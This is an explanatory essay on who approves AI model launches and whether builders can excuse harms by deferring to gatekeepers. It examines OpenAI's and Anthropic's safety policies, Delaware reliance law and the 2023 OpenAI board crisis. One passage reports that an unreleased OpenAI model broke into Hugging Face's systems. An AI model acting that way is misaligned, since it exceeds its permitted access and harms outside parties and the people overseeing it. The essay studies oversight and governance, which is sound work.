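# Who decides AI model launches, and whether builders can say that others do

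## The excuse and what it assumes about gatekeepers

At companies that develop artificial intelligence, researchers and engineers usually train and test a model, and executives, a committee or a board of directors then decide whether to release it to the public. A *builder* is an employee who helps with research, engineering, training or testing but has no formal power to approve a release. A *gatekeeper* is a person or group whose job is to approve, delay or refuse a *launch*, which is when the company makes the model available to outside users.

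Builders can point to this division of labour when a model does harm. Suppose an engineer, Ruth, spends a year making a model better at writing software. Her company launches it, and criminals use it to break into a hospital's records. When a friend asks whether she feels responsible, Ruth replies, "I build it, others decide whether to ship it." She is making a *role excuse*, the claim that one is not to blame for a harm because preventing it was another person's job.

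Interview studies have recorded similar claims. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus's 2023 interview study of engineers found that people who make AI components take responsibility only for the parts they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. The developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) wanted to prevent harm, and one who worked on healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, but the developers still left the main responsibility with users. Ruth instead assigns responsibility to people above her in her own company. Hers is the better version of the excuse, because checking a product for danger is a gatekeeper's job, and users have rarely agreed to do it.

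### The argument in steps

In full, Ruth's answer runs as follows.

1. The model can harm outsiders only if the company launches it. (Factual.)
2. Gatekeepers decide whether to launch it, and Ruth does not. (Factual.)
3. The gatekeepers can recognise a launch that is too dangerous, and they can and will stop it. (Factual.)
4. Ruth has good grounds for believing premise 3. (Factual as to what she has seen and heard; a matter of judgement as to whether that is enough.)
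5. Someone who has good grounds for trusting others to prevent a harm is not to blame if they fail. (Moral.)
6. So Ruth is not to blame for the break-in at the hospital.

Philosophers dispute premise 5, particularly those who write on the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems answerable for it. Even if premise 5 is true, the excuse also requires the other four premises, whose truth depends on how particular companies work.

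Strictly, Ruth's excuse doesn't need premise 3. If her gatekeepers were incompetent but everything she could see suggested otherwise, she may still keep her excuse. In practice the two premises are hard to separate, because Ruth works inside the company, where failures in gatekeeping are easier to notice than they are from outside.

### From training to launch

Premise 1 looks like the safest of the five. Whether it is true depends on where in a model's life the gate stands.

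Training starts with a long run on thousands of chips, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Further training turns the model into a usable assistant. People or automated checks score its answers, and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. Along the way, builders measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding security flaws, and try to provoke it into misbehaving, which is called red-teaming. Meanwhile, staff may start using the model for their own coding and research. This *internal deployment* often begins before anyone has decided whether to launch. Finally, builders add safeguards for public use, such as filters on dangerous requests, and launch the model to a few customers or to everyone.

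A company can put a gate before the big training run, before internal deployment, before launch, or before it widens a limited launch. It can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy.

Ruth's phrase "whether to ship it" refers to the launch gate, which comes late. Before then, a thief might copy the model during testing, or staff might give it access to their systems and find that it has done damage outside the company. In both cases Ruth's work has hurt outsiders without anyone deciding to ship it, so premise 1 is false and the excuse fails. Another problem with a late gate is that by the time the gatekeepers meet, the company has spent the money and perhaps promised customers a date.

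### Five conditions on a gatekeeper

What would make premise 3 true? Suppose Ruth's company has a launch committee, and take away its virtues one at a time.

The first consideration is **independence**. If the members earn a bonus for launching on schedule, they have a reason to approve the model whether or not it is dangerous, so Ruth can learn little from their approval. American judges ask a similar question about company directors. In *Brehm v. Eisner*, a 2000 Delaware Supreme Court case about a pay deal at Disney, the test was whether personal interest, or domination by someone else, left the directors unable to judge a claim objectively. No employee is wholly independent of an employer, so a staff committee's independence is a matter of degree.

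Independent people may still lack competence. A committee that cannot interpret a test of hacking ability may be as confident approving a dangerous model as a safe one. Ruth, who can interpret the test, would then be deferring to people who understand it less well than she does.

Gatekeepers need **information**, because even competent people can judge only what reaches them. Suppose a colleague of Ruth's finds that the model writes working malware, and the result stays in a team folder. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem between companies. A firm that uses an AI system is responsible for managing its risks but may not know what they are. Its suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, or may not notice that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when several suppliers' technologies interact. All of this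 can also happen between teams in a single company. This condition is awkward for Ruth because she is one of the people who must supply the information, and a builder who withholds a worrying result cannot later use the committee's approval as an excuse.

The next question is whether the committee has the authority to stop a launch. If it can only advise, and the chief executive may launch over its objection, then the chief executive is the real gatekeeper. Ruth then has to ask all the same questions about the chief executive, who may have a much larger stake in the launch.

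The last point is **use**, since a committee with the power to refuse may never have refused, delayed or attached a condition to anything. This does not prove that it would fail, because a new committee could work perfectly on its first day. But a new committee cannot supply a reason to trust it, so a missing record damages premise 4 more than premise 3. Records also need interpreting. Forty approvals and no refusals might mean that the committee is a rubber stamp, or that builders fix problems early because they expect the committee to catch them.

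### How good the grounds must be

Premise 4 requires *reasonable reliance*, which means trusting another's judgement on grounds that would satisfy a careful person in the same position. Lawyers have already worked out such a standard for company directors, who constantly act on advice they cannot check.

The best-known version is section 141(e) of the corporation law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees, committees and outside advisers. If the adviser is an expert, the director must reasonably believe the matter is within their competence, and the expert must have been chosen with reasonable care.

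The Disney case shows how forgiving this can be. In 1995 the board approved an employment contract for Michael Ovitz on the advice of a pay expert, Graef Crystal. Nobody added up what Ovitz would collect if he left early without being at fault, and Crystal later said he wished somebody had. The court held that an expert's hindsight does not defeat the directors' defence. It then gave examples of what would:

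- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe the advice was within the expert's competence;
- the expert was a careless choice, and the carelessness was theirs;
- they missed something so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised;
- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

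Much of this also applies to Ruth. The first item is stricter than it looks, because an engineer who never thought about the launch committee until the hospital called did not rely on it.

Directors can also lose protection because of what they know. Rokas (2018) explains in *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* that they need not investigate an expert's report themselves, but the courts require "good faith, not blind reliance". The defence fails if directors systematically ignore red flags, if they know from their own expertise or an employee's tip that the advice is wrong, or if they accept only the advice they like. Lawyers disagree about directors who did not know the advice was wrong but should have. Rokas reads the Delaware decisions as not counting that as bad faith, while the law firm Perkins Coie warns in *Board Duties* (2022) that protection has limits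 for a director who "should have known better". Rokas does think that courts should weigh the director's own expertise, and this especially limits builders, because the better Ruth understands the model, the less she can rely on someone else's approval of it.

A personal stake matters too. Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, objects that Delaware's Court of Chancery has limited the defence to directors with no personal interest in the deal. Uebler argues that the statute contains no such limit, and that an honest director with a stake should not have to guarantee an expert's advice. If the court is right, relying on the gatekeepers is a weaker excuse for a builder whose shares rise with every launch. On Uebler's reading, the shares alone would not defeat the excuse, but she would still need to have relied on the gatekeepers in good faith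 and on reasonable grounds.

### Where the comparison with directors breaks down

Section 141(e) covers members of boards and their committees. Some states also cover officers. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.42*, for example, officers may rely on competent staff unless they know something that makes the reliance unwarranted. Ruth is neither a director nor an officer.

More seriously, Ruth relies in the opposite direction. Directors, who have the power to decide, rely on people who know more than they do. Ruth has the knowledge but not the power to decide, and she may be one of the employees whose reports the directors rely on. If the board approves a launch because the engineers raised no alarm, and the engineers raise no alarm because the board will decide, each side is trusting a check that nobody has made.

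A Delaware court has addressed something close to this position. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) concerned a head of human resources whom stockholders accused of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The judge held that officers have their own duty of oversight, even though the board has one too. They must report red flags in their own area to those above them, and may have to report a particularly egregious one outside it. The judge assumed the allegations were true, and the court later dismissed the suit on procedural grounds. Although the case concerned a senior officer, the reasoning contradicts the idea that a duty held by people higher up relieves those below them of any duty.

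The directors' defence also deals with claims that they failed the company or its stockholders. Ruth's model hurt strangers, and the law on such injuries is much less favourable to her from the start. Under section 7.01 of the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, agents answer for their own torts (wrongful acts that injure others) whether or not the employer is also liable. Business Law Today gives the example of someone who negligently causes a car accident while driving for work. In *Castellazzo v David's New Beginnings*, a recent case reported in the New York Appellate Digest (2026), a customer alleged an injury from a facial treatment, and the employee remained in the case even though the employer might also be liable. Having an answerable employer is therefore no defence by itself. This does not make Ruth liable, since she did not break into the hospital and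 a court would first have to find some wrongful act of her own.

Legal liability is also different from moral blame. The judges in *Brehm v. Eisner* distinguished the legal minimum from ideals of good governance, which the law does not enforce. Ruth could comfortably meet the legal standard for directors and still deserve some criticism.

### Excuse, justification and degrees of blame

Suppose Ruth said instead that the launch was right because the model did far more good than harm. That would be a *justification*, which denies that she did anything wrong, and it would not matter whether the gatekeepers were any good. An *excuse* admits that the act was wrong but denies blame for it. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, gives the usual definition that a person has a full excuse for an act exactly when the act was wrong and the person is not at all culpable for it.

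The line between excuse and justification is less clear than the definition suggests. In Bruno's example, Iggy sweetens a friend's coffee from his own sugar jar, with no way of knowing that the sugar contains poison. If the facts alone determine what one ought to do, Iggy acted wrongly but has an excuse. If one's evidence determines it, he did nothing wrong. Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) likewise holds that a reasonable but mistaken belief can justify an action. So if Ruth's trust in the committee was reasonable, some philosophers would say her work was permissible, although she asked only to be excused. Either way, her case depends on how good her evidence was.

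Sliwa (2020) notes in *Excuse without Exculpation* that ignorance of fact is a good defence only when it reflects neither recklessness nor negligence. If Ruth wrongly believed, after reasonable enquiry, that the committee had seen the malware result, she made a mistake of fact. If she knew that the committee was a formality and thought it none of her business, her mistake was moral, and philosophers disagree on whether moral mistakes excuse anyone. Rosen thinks they can, so long as the person was not careless in forming the belief, while Harman thinks they make matters worse. Sliwa holds that excuses vary in strength, and that moral ignorance may reduce blame without removing it. Similarly, if the committee is competent and well informed but only partly independent, Ruth may still have an excuse, though a weaker one.

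Whether Ruth is to blame for a launch also depends on what she could have known before it, while her blame for continuing to contribute depends on everything she has learned since. If the committee approved the model without reading the tests, and Ruth finds this out from the hospital investigation, her excuse for that launch may still hold. But she cannot use it again if she then goes back to work on the next model with the same committee in place.

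### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Company rules can give someone formal authority to refuse a launch, and sometimes specify what information that person must receive. But the rules are not evidence that anyone follows them, and the company can usually rewrite them.

Testimony comes closer to showing what happens in practice, especially under oath, where lying carries a penalty. Witnesses can report what a board knew and when, but they also forget, and in a lawsuit or public quarrel they often favor one side.

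Reports of particular launches give some evidence of how gatekeepers use their power. But harmful launches make news far more often than quiet refusals, so a count of published cases will probably understate how often gatekeepers say no. Counting delays could overstate how often they refuse for safety, since a company may hold a model back because it is short of chips and say the reason is safety. Investigations of incidents can reconstruct in detail who saw which warning, but the investigators may work for the company concerned. They also know the outcome, so a warning that looks glaring in their report may have been one of hundreds at the time.

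Outside reviewers have less reason to flatter anyone, and they can test competence and information directly by checking whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. But they generally see only what the company agrees to show them. Finding a serious fault is therefore more informative than finding none, because reviewers may not have seen the material that would reveal one.

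## What company rules say about who approves a launch

Ruth's excuse begins with the claim that somebody else decides. Several AI companies have published safety policies that name the decision-maker, so an outsider can check who it is and whether they can refuse a launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and external oversight, among the features that such policies share. A committee that can only advise would not support Ruth's excuse, because it doesn't decide whether to launch.

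### OpenAI's chain of decision

The main document at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three dangers: AI that helps with biological and chemical weapons, AI that helps with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. For each, OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from a known route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. The framework applies to every frontier model (roughly, the most advanced models) that OpenAI plans to launch, and to some systems that only staff will use.

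A model with dangerous capabilities reaches the public by the following steps.

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders.
2. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
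4. The SAG recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes stronger ones or different launch conditions.
5. OpenAI Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to launch.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

In Appendix B of the framework, "leadership" means one person, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. This person makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

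Leadership can also decide without hearing from the SAG. OpenAI says the SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't vote a launch down or delay it by refusing to finish its review. Leadership appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. A member who objected too often might not be reappointed. The SAG must also try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

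This arrangement has some merit. It helps to have one identifiable person answer for the decision, and a committee that could stall indefinitely might hold back a useful model without ever having to defend a refusal. But if Ruth worked at OpenAI and told her friend that the safety group decides, she would be wrong about her own company. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the framework, also says clearly that the SAG's guidance goes to Leadership "for final decisions".

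Another problem for Ruth would be that the procedure might not have covered her kind of harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The theft of one hospital's records falls far below that threshold. OpenAI has other safety measures for lesser harms, and safeguards against catastrophic hacking would probably stop some ordinary hacking too. Still, if the SAG approves a model, it has concluded only that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so Ruth can't treat the approval as a finding that no hospital will be harmed.

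### When a rival launches first

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

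If a rival releases a model that writes malware for anyone who asks, criminals can use that model, so OpenAI's filters prevent less harm, while honest customers still put up with the refusals. Relaxing the filters might then add little danger.

The worry is a race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes its safeguards because another has. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this, since two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other. But a third company with no safeguards would leave both with a very low minimum to meet.

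Nobody outside OpenAI has to confirm that the conditions hold, and the clause does not require the board's approval. Rivals can also affect a decision through the SAG's routine assessments of a model's safeguards, where one factor is the risk that other companies' models already pose. The SAG can consider this risk without any public announcement.

### What the attorneys general added

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI.

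When directors of OpenAI's new corporation deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI places this rule in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which is harder to change than a company policy.

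The agreements also strengthen the SSC. It remains a committee of the nonprofit, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even where the risk thresholds would allow the launch. For example, it could stop a model that the SAG had found to be below the High threshold and the chief executive had approved. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

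The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the chair may attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. This helps with the condition of information, but the memorandum does not ensure that the chair receives a worrying test result that never reaches the directors.

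The mission-only rule also has a gap, because it binds directors, while the chief executive or a designate decides on launches. A chief executive who sits on the board is bound when acting as a director, but the wording does not extend the rule to decisions made as a manager, or to a designate who is not a director. A defender of the agreements could answer that the directors supervise management and would have to step in if management launched a dangerous model for the money. That seems right, provided the directors find out in time.

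It is also unclear whether a launch can go ahead if the SSC does nothing. Under the Preparedness Framework, a launch goes ahead unless the board reverses it. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit and the corporation must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which seems to mean that a launch must wait for the SSC's approval. If the committee is too busy to review a model, the corporation could launch it under the framework but, on this reading, not under the memorandum.

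The contract would presumably settle the question. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, so outsiders do not know what the SSC's approval right covers in practice. The committee has evidently used the right, since Kolter has testified that it twice formally requested a delay.

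The memorandum binds OpenAI more firmly than any company policy, because OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent and disputes go to a California court. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, although the memorandum does not expressly require the attorney general to approve the change. Ruth could do little with the memorandum, because its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

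### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore has two overlapping documents, which differ in several ways.

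The new framework sets a lower threshold for harm, covering the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

However, it applies mainly to models OpenAI has launched externally, and to internal use only in some cases. It also lacks the Preparedness Framework's instruction to halt development of a model with Critical capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Both gaps matter if a model causes harm before launch.

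Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the old one. The criticism is fair on internal use and halting development, but less convincing on outside testing. Not For Private Gain contrasts the newer statement that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" expert input with the Preparedness Framework's commitment to work with third parties. But that older commitment was never very firm, because it applies only if OpenAI thinks a launch warrants outside testing, and only if such testing is available.

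The OpenAI document assigns legal compliance to two companies in the group, one for California and one for the European Union. It refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for how launch decisions work, so the chief executive or a designate still decides whether to launch.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it fails to comply with the newer framework. But the roles of the SAG and the chief executive appear in the older one, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily. A court would have to decide whether a cross-reference is enough to give Appendix B any legal force.

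### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. The latest, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, was still listed first when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

The procedure centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or launch plans that depend on it can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that has a say in choosing directors.

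Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every launch. If a new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis when it launches the model. For launches between reports, the most relevant rule is that the officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the builders of those models rely heavily on that officer.

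The officer can apparently block a plan by withholding approval, since the report needs the approval of both people. But the Anthropic policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree, and it does not specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can appoint and dismiss the officer, the officer's approval is a less independent check than it appears.

In an ordinary launch, the Trust mostly receives information. It gets regular briefings, and the board must consult it about changes to the policy. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. These powers are useful for finding out whether a past decision was sound, but they do not include a veto over the launch. Outside review also tends to come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within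 a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have already approved the report before reviewers receive it.

The one exception is when Anthropic defends a launch by arguing that its model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If this argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic's rule is stricter on this point than OpenAI's clause about rivals, which requires no such extra approval.

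Someone still has to decide whether the argument played a major role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February version, describes the trigger more broadly, as a decision that rests partly on such an argument. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish more analysis if the argument played a partial role, but must involve the board and the Trust only if it played a major one. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision would otherwise be final, makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy.

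### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Earlier versions of the RSP contained a firmer promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company was to stop training any model that crossed a set capability threshold unless it was sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February.

In its current policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now promises to delay only in particular circumstances. One is when it has a highly capable model, meaning one that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Another is when all competitors with such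 models can show strong safety measures, in which case Anthropic must match them before continuing.

This leaves out the case that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that its commitments do not cover, and nothing in the policy stops it from doing so. The gatekeepers at Anthropic therefore have as much authority to refuse a launch as they had before February, but the rules require them to use it in fewer cases, so Ruth would have to trust their judgement more.

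### The two companies side by side

| Company and situation | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Does the decider also answer for revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, launches under the Preparedness Framework | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designate | The board can reverse the decision; the SSC can halt the release | The chief executive does; for a designate it depends on their job |
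| Anthropic, ordinary case | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy names nobody, though the board keeps its general power over the chief executive | The chief executive does; the policy does not specify for the officer |
| Anthropic, where comparison with rivals plays a major role | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust | The board or the Trust can withhold approval | The chief executive does; the Trust is outside the company's management |

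The last column is based on a chief executive's job, since neither company's policy mentions sales targets. A chief executive answers to the company's owners for how the business does. The stakes at Anthropic rose further in November 2026, when it launched a roadshow for its initial public offering, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. *Not For Private Gain* cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares in 2027 or sooner.

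### Twelve companies' policies compared

The most systematic comparison of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by a group at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and gives relevant quotations, reasons and a suggestion for improvement for each score. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The governance criteria include decision-making, internal challenge, audit and board oversight.

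Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If so, weak governance is harder to excuse than weak risk analysis, because a company needs no new science to write down who can veto a launch.

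Yet many companies had not written down who approves a launch. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was not clear who had the final decision or a veto. This gives the companies wide discretion and weakens California's law. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is hard to show a violation when the company has promised only to consider a pause.

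The study also assessed whether companies had a senior executive specifically responsible for risk. Only Anthropic described such a position in detail, scoring 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar and scored 25%. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI documented no such officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues note that in other dangerous industries both arrangements help prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety.

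For a builder at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, this rules out one answer to who the "others" are. A committee or an ordinary executive there might still be able to stop a launch, but the builder would need to know which committee or executive before relying on them.

The percentages have limitations. The benchmark comes from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it, and Siméon Campos, one of the authors, had helped write the proposal the criteria are based on. A different group might have chosen other criteria or weights. The scores also measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good the commitment is. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026, so the score includes credit for some promises the company has since withdrawn and omits some powers the Trust has since gained.

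A rule can also be clear about who decides without restraining that person. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, for example, makes it very clear that the chief executive can ignore the SAG.

### Who can change the rules

A rule does little to restrain people who can rewrite it. At OpenAI, the SAG makes a recommendation on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive then decides under the standard procedure unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic's rule is better on paper, but the RSP had five versions in less than five months, which suggests that the rule has not been much of an obstacle. Not all the changes loosened the policy, though, and the April one gave the Trust more power.

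Rules can also be incomplete when a company needs them. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a model with Critical capability would require. It expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and it was to halt development until it had specified the safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical capability in cyberattacks. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training, a hold on its largest planned training run, and stricter isolation and monitoring. OpenAI also promised to revise its safety framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*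 (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun.

According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without updating the framework. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its safe training practices.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have settled in advance. OpenAI could reply that its rule required it to specify adequate safeguards before continuing, but not in any particular document. On the wording alone, that reply has some force. But it also means the company decided for itself, under pressure and with a valuable model awaiting release, what the standard was and whether it had met it.

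### How much authority the rules give

Both companies easily meet the condition of authority if it requires only that somebody can say no, since a chief executive can always cancel a launch. Ruth should want more than this, because the chief executive has strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Her trust is much better justified if someone else can also stop the launch.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can stop a launch, and a public authority has an agreement that the committee will keep that power. The Safety Advisory Group sees the test results first and probably understands them best, but it can't stop a launch. An OpenAI builder who says that the safety experts would have stopped a dangerous launch is therefore wrong about who has that power. Anthropic's rules ordinarily provide a weaker check. Its Responsible Scaling Officer can probably block a plan, and its board can overrule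 the chief executive, as any board can, but the company needs approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust only when it relies on a comparison with its rivals.

The documents do not show how people use these powers. An OpenAI chief executive could follow every SAG recommendation or reject them all and still comply with Appendix B. The policies also do not disclose whom the chief executive has designated, how long the SSC has to review the evidence before a launch date, or whether Anthropic's officer has ever refused to sign.

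Builders can find out more easily than outsiders. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Ruth could tell whether the chief executive had followed the recommendation by comparing it with what the company then launched. Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff at both companies can also report suspected breaches of the policy. These provisions give a conscientious builder some evidence for premise 4, but builders who never asked can't easily claim to have reasonably relied on a recommendation they could have read.

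## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors who voted against him were the company's most senior gatekeepers, and they complained that he had made it impossible for them to supervise the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board reinstated him. Five days after his dismissal, Altman had his job back, and most of those directors were leaving the board.

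### The board's powers

At the time, a nonprofit controlled the business that made ChatGPT. Microsoft and other investors could own part of the business but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. A majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive, and the bylaws also let a majority remove a fellow director without warning or a formal meeting.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on technology and security.

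The outside directors easily met the condition of independence. Nathan Labenz pointed out in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that they served for little or no pay and held no shares that would gain value if the company succeeded. But according to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley later testified that the structure also needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

The directors evidently had no routine part in approving launches. They could tell Altman to stop a launch they thought was too dangerous, or dismiss him if he refused, but they had to know about the launch first.

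### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). She repeated this under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that she found out from screenshots and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things".

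Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But Toner has no such tie and gave the same account two years before the trial. "The board" here must mean the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors who also worked at the company.

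Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This makes it easier to see why Altman might not have thought the launch worth a board meeting. But their reply doesn't contradict Toner and Zilis, and it leaves Altman to decide what to tell the board that was supposed to supervise him.

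The stronger model, GPT-4, was already in testing by then. Labenz, whose company was an OpenAI customer, got early access in August 2022 and joined the red team. After two months he told OpenAI that he supported a launch but that the company did not have the model under control. He asked whether there were any conditions for releasing it, and staff wouldn't tell him. So he contacted a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was strong, but had never used it.

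OpenAI then removed Labenz from the red team for talking to people outside the company. He had consulted friends in AI safety research, so the complaint had some basis. When the director looked into his concerns, staff told her not to trust him, and she wrote back that she would handle the matter internally.

This is one man's account of a dispute he lost, although the same essay praises Altman and much of OpenAI's later safety work. Labenz also blames the board. The director was confident she could get access to GPT-4 if she wanted it, but apparently hadn't asked. That was a failure on her part, regardless of what Altman had told her.

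### The Deployment Safety Board

In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to approve releases. It had the most direct control over launches, and OpenAI's directors depended on reports of its decisions.

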